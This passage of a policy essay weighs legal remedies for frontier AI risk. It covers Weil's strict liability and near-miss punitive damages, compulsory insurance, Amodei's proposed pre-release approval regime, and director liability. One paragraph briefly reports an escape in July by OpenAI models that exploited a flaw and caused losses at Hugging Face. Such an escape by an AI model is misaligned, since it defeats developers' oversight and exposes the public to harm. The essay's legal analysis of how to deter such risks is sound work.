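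The first part of Weil's remedy is strict liability, which means paying for harm even without carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities to which American courts already apply that rule. The other two parts, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice of one of his talks, are insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

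The punitive damages would fall due after a near miss, a smaller accident that the company can afford and that comes from the same kind of risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In simplified form, the extra award would be

D = U / q

where U is the expected harm that the company would never pay for and q is the chance of a near miss that leads to a judgment.

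In the earlier Hand formula example, a $40 billion developer could release a model at a 5 percent risk or delay at a cost of $3 billion. The expected harm was $10 billion, of which shareholders bore only $2 billion, so U is the other $8 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 20 percent, D is $8 billion divided by 0.2, or $40 billion. Releasing now would then cost shareholders $10 billion on average, compared with $3 billion for delay, and directors who cared only about profit would wait.

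The example also shows where the method fails. An award of $40 billion would take everything the company has. If near misses were half as likely, D would be $80 billion, which the company could not pay. If the forecast were 0.5 percent instead of 5, D would be a manageable $4 billion, but waiting would no longer be worth the cost. The method therefore works best when developers are rich and small accidents are much more common than large ones. Weil concedes in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if warning shots are unlikely.

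OpenAI's July escape is the kind of accident he has in mind. Hugging Face's losses were tiny next to the harm that an uncontrolled model might do, and punitive damages would charge OpenAI for running that larger risk. Strict liability spares judges from deciding whether the board should have believed a forecast, but to set the punitive award they would have to estimate for themselves how likely the same conduct was to end in catastrophe.

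Critics also worry that developers would prevent the small accidents without making catastrophe any less likely, for instance by patching the one flaw that the escaping models had used. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a company would pay most for accidents whose prevention would also have made catastrophe less likely. The principle is right, but applying it requires another estimate that nobody can check.

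The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. A punitive award of $4 billion on top of $10 million in compensation would be 400 times the compensation. Weil calls his proposals much more controversial than his account of existing law, although he says most objections come from people who doubt the danger or the proposals' political prospects.

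Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for a forecast risk before any accident. An insurer who believed the 5 percent estimate would charge far more to cover a release now than one in three months. But insurers have been trying to exclude AI, and if nobody sells the cover, a duty to buy it amounts to a ban. Kierans and colleagues describe a compromise for nuclear power, an American law of 1957 that caps operators' liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Victims get money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage, and operators have no more reason to avoid losses above it than Weil's bankrupt company.

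### Approval before training and release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation with five elements, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do at banks. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one, and could not train or deploy models whose safety had fallen behind their abilities.

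Under this plan, the paper with the 5 percent forecast would go to an official who earned nothing from the release. Directors who defied the official's refusal would be liable even under the present bad-faith test, because they would be knowingly breaking the law. Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic has started by adopting weaker versions of these rules itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh notes that the law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic's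 14-day wait could grow over time.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support some directors' claim that investors would never forgive a delay.

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that people tend to understand a technology's effects only when it has become hard to control. He thought laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed their target, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Evaluators inside the companies are meant to supply some of the missing information. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why they might be needed, since the regulator certified the aircraft although Boeing had not properly explained its new software.

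A regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, in which a federal agency would test models before release but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The tests would restrain developers only to the extent that the agency could keep up. A power to block releases avoids that gap, but an overworked agency might approve models without much study.

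Other critics distrust Amodei as the source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. A rival's suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that bound Anthropic as tightly as everyone else would burden the leader at least as much as its rivals. Who has to comply would matter more than Amodei's motives. Anthropic's June proposal, for example, covered companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026).

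Government approval could make it harder to hold directors liable. TEPCO's directors won on appeal partly because the regulator had never insisted on the tsunami assessment, and Delaware directors whose company held a government licence would be even less likely to appear to have acted in bad faith. Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises much of Amodei's essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but agrees with him about this. However, they are discussing claims by injured people against the company, and a licence would still help directors defend themselves against their own shareholders.

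### Objections that apply to several rules

The rules differ most in whether they do anything before a disaster and whether a board can escape them by not knowing.

| Rule | Who pays or is punished | Effect before any harm | Does ignorance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Directors, rarely | Little | Yes, unless deliberate |
| Duty to answer | Directors | Penalty for silence | No |
| Market benchmark | Directors | A public warning | Not if outsiders run the market |
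| Named executives | Executives | Penalty if a rule is broken | Little in Britain, none under *Park* |
| Company liability | The company | Insurance premiums | Not under strict liability |
| Prior approval | The company | Regulator can refuse | No |

Any rule that uses a forecast as evidence gives a board a reason not to commission one. Requiring forecasts is the simplest answer, but staff who know that a plaintiff will read their estimate may still understate the risk. A US statute partly solves this problem for air accidents by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports out of suits for damages. A similar rule could stop injured people from using an internal forecast to prove negligence, but still let a court see whether the directors responded to it. Victims would lose some of their best evidence, so the rule makes more sense where the company is strictly liable and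 they don't need to prove negligence.

Damages are useless against a catastrophe that destroys the company or leaves no one to sue, however wealthy the directors are. In such cases, a rule can influence a board only through consequences that come earlier, such as an insurance premium, a refused licence or a fine for not responding to a forecast. Weil's near-miss damages are likewise meant to impose part of the liability before a catastrophe.

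Developers also argue that if they hold back, a less careful rival will do the work. Suppose that waiting three months cuts a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe from 5 percent to 1, but may prompt a rival to launch an untested model that carries a 5 percent risk of its own. If there is a 50 percent chance that the rival reacts this way, the total risk is about 3.5 percent, so waiting still helps, but by much less. If the chance is above 80 percent, waiting makes things worse. If the rival was going to launch anyway, however, waiting reduces the total risk by the full four percentage points. A director who relies on the argument should therefore have evidence of how rivals would respond to a delay.

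Weil accepts that courts could not sensibly hold a developer liable for provoking its rivals to hurry. A rule that covers every developer reduces the problem, at least within one country. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by over a year. Changes to directors' duties are the weakest tool here, because those duties depend on where a company is incorporated. SpaceX has already left Delaware for Texas, and other companies could follow. A safety statute or a claim by injured people can reach a company wherever it is incorporated.

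Shareholders are also poorly placed to protect the public, since they have no financial reason to stop a release that endangers outsiders but is profitable on average. Britain and the United States let public officials punish bank managers and food executives, and an attorney general or safety regulator could likewise enforce a duty to answer forecasts and collect the penalty. Officials have limited budgets and bring few such cases, as the record of the British regime shows. But a board's failure to answer would cost little to prove, because the only evidence needed is the forecast and the absence of a reply.
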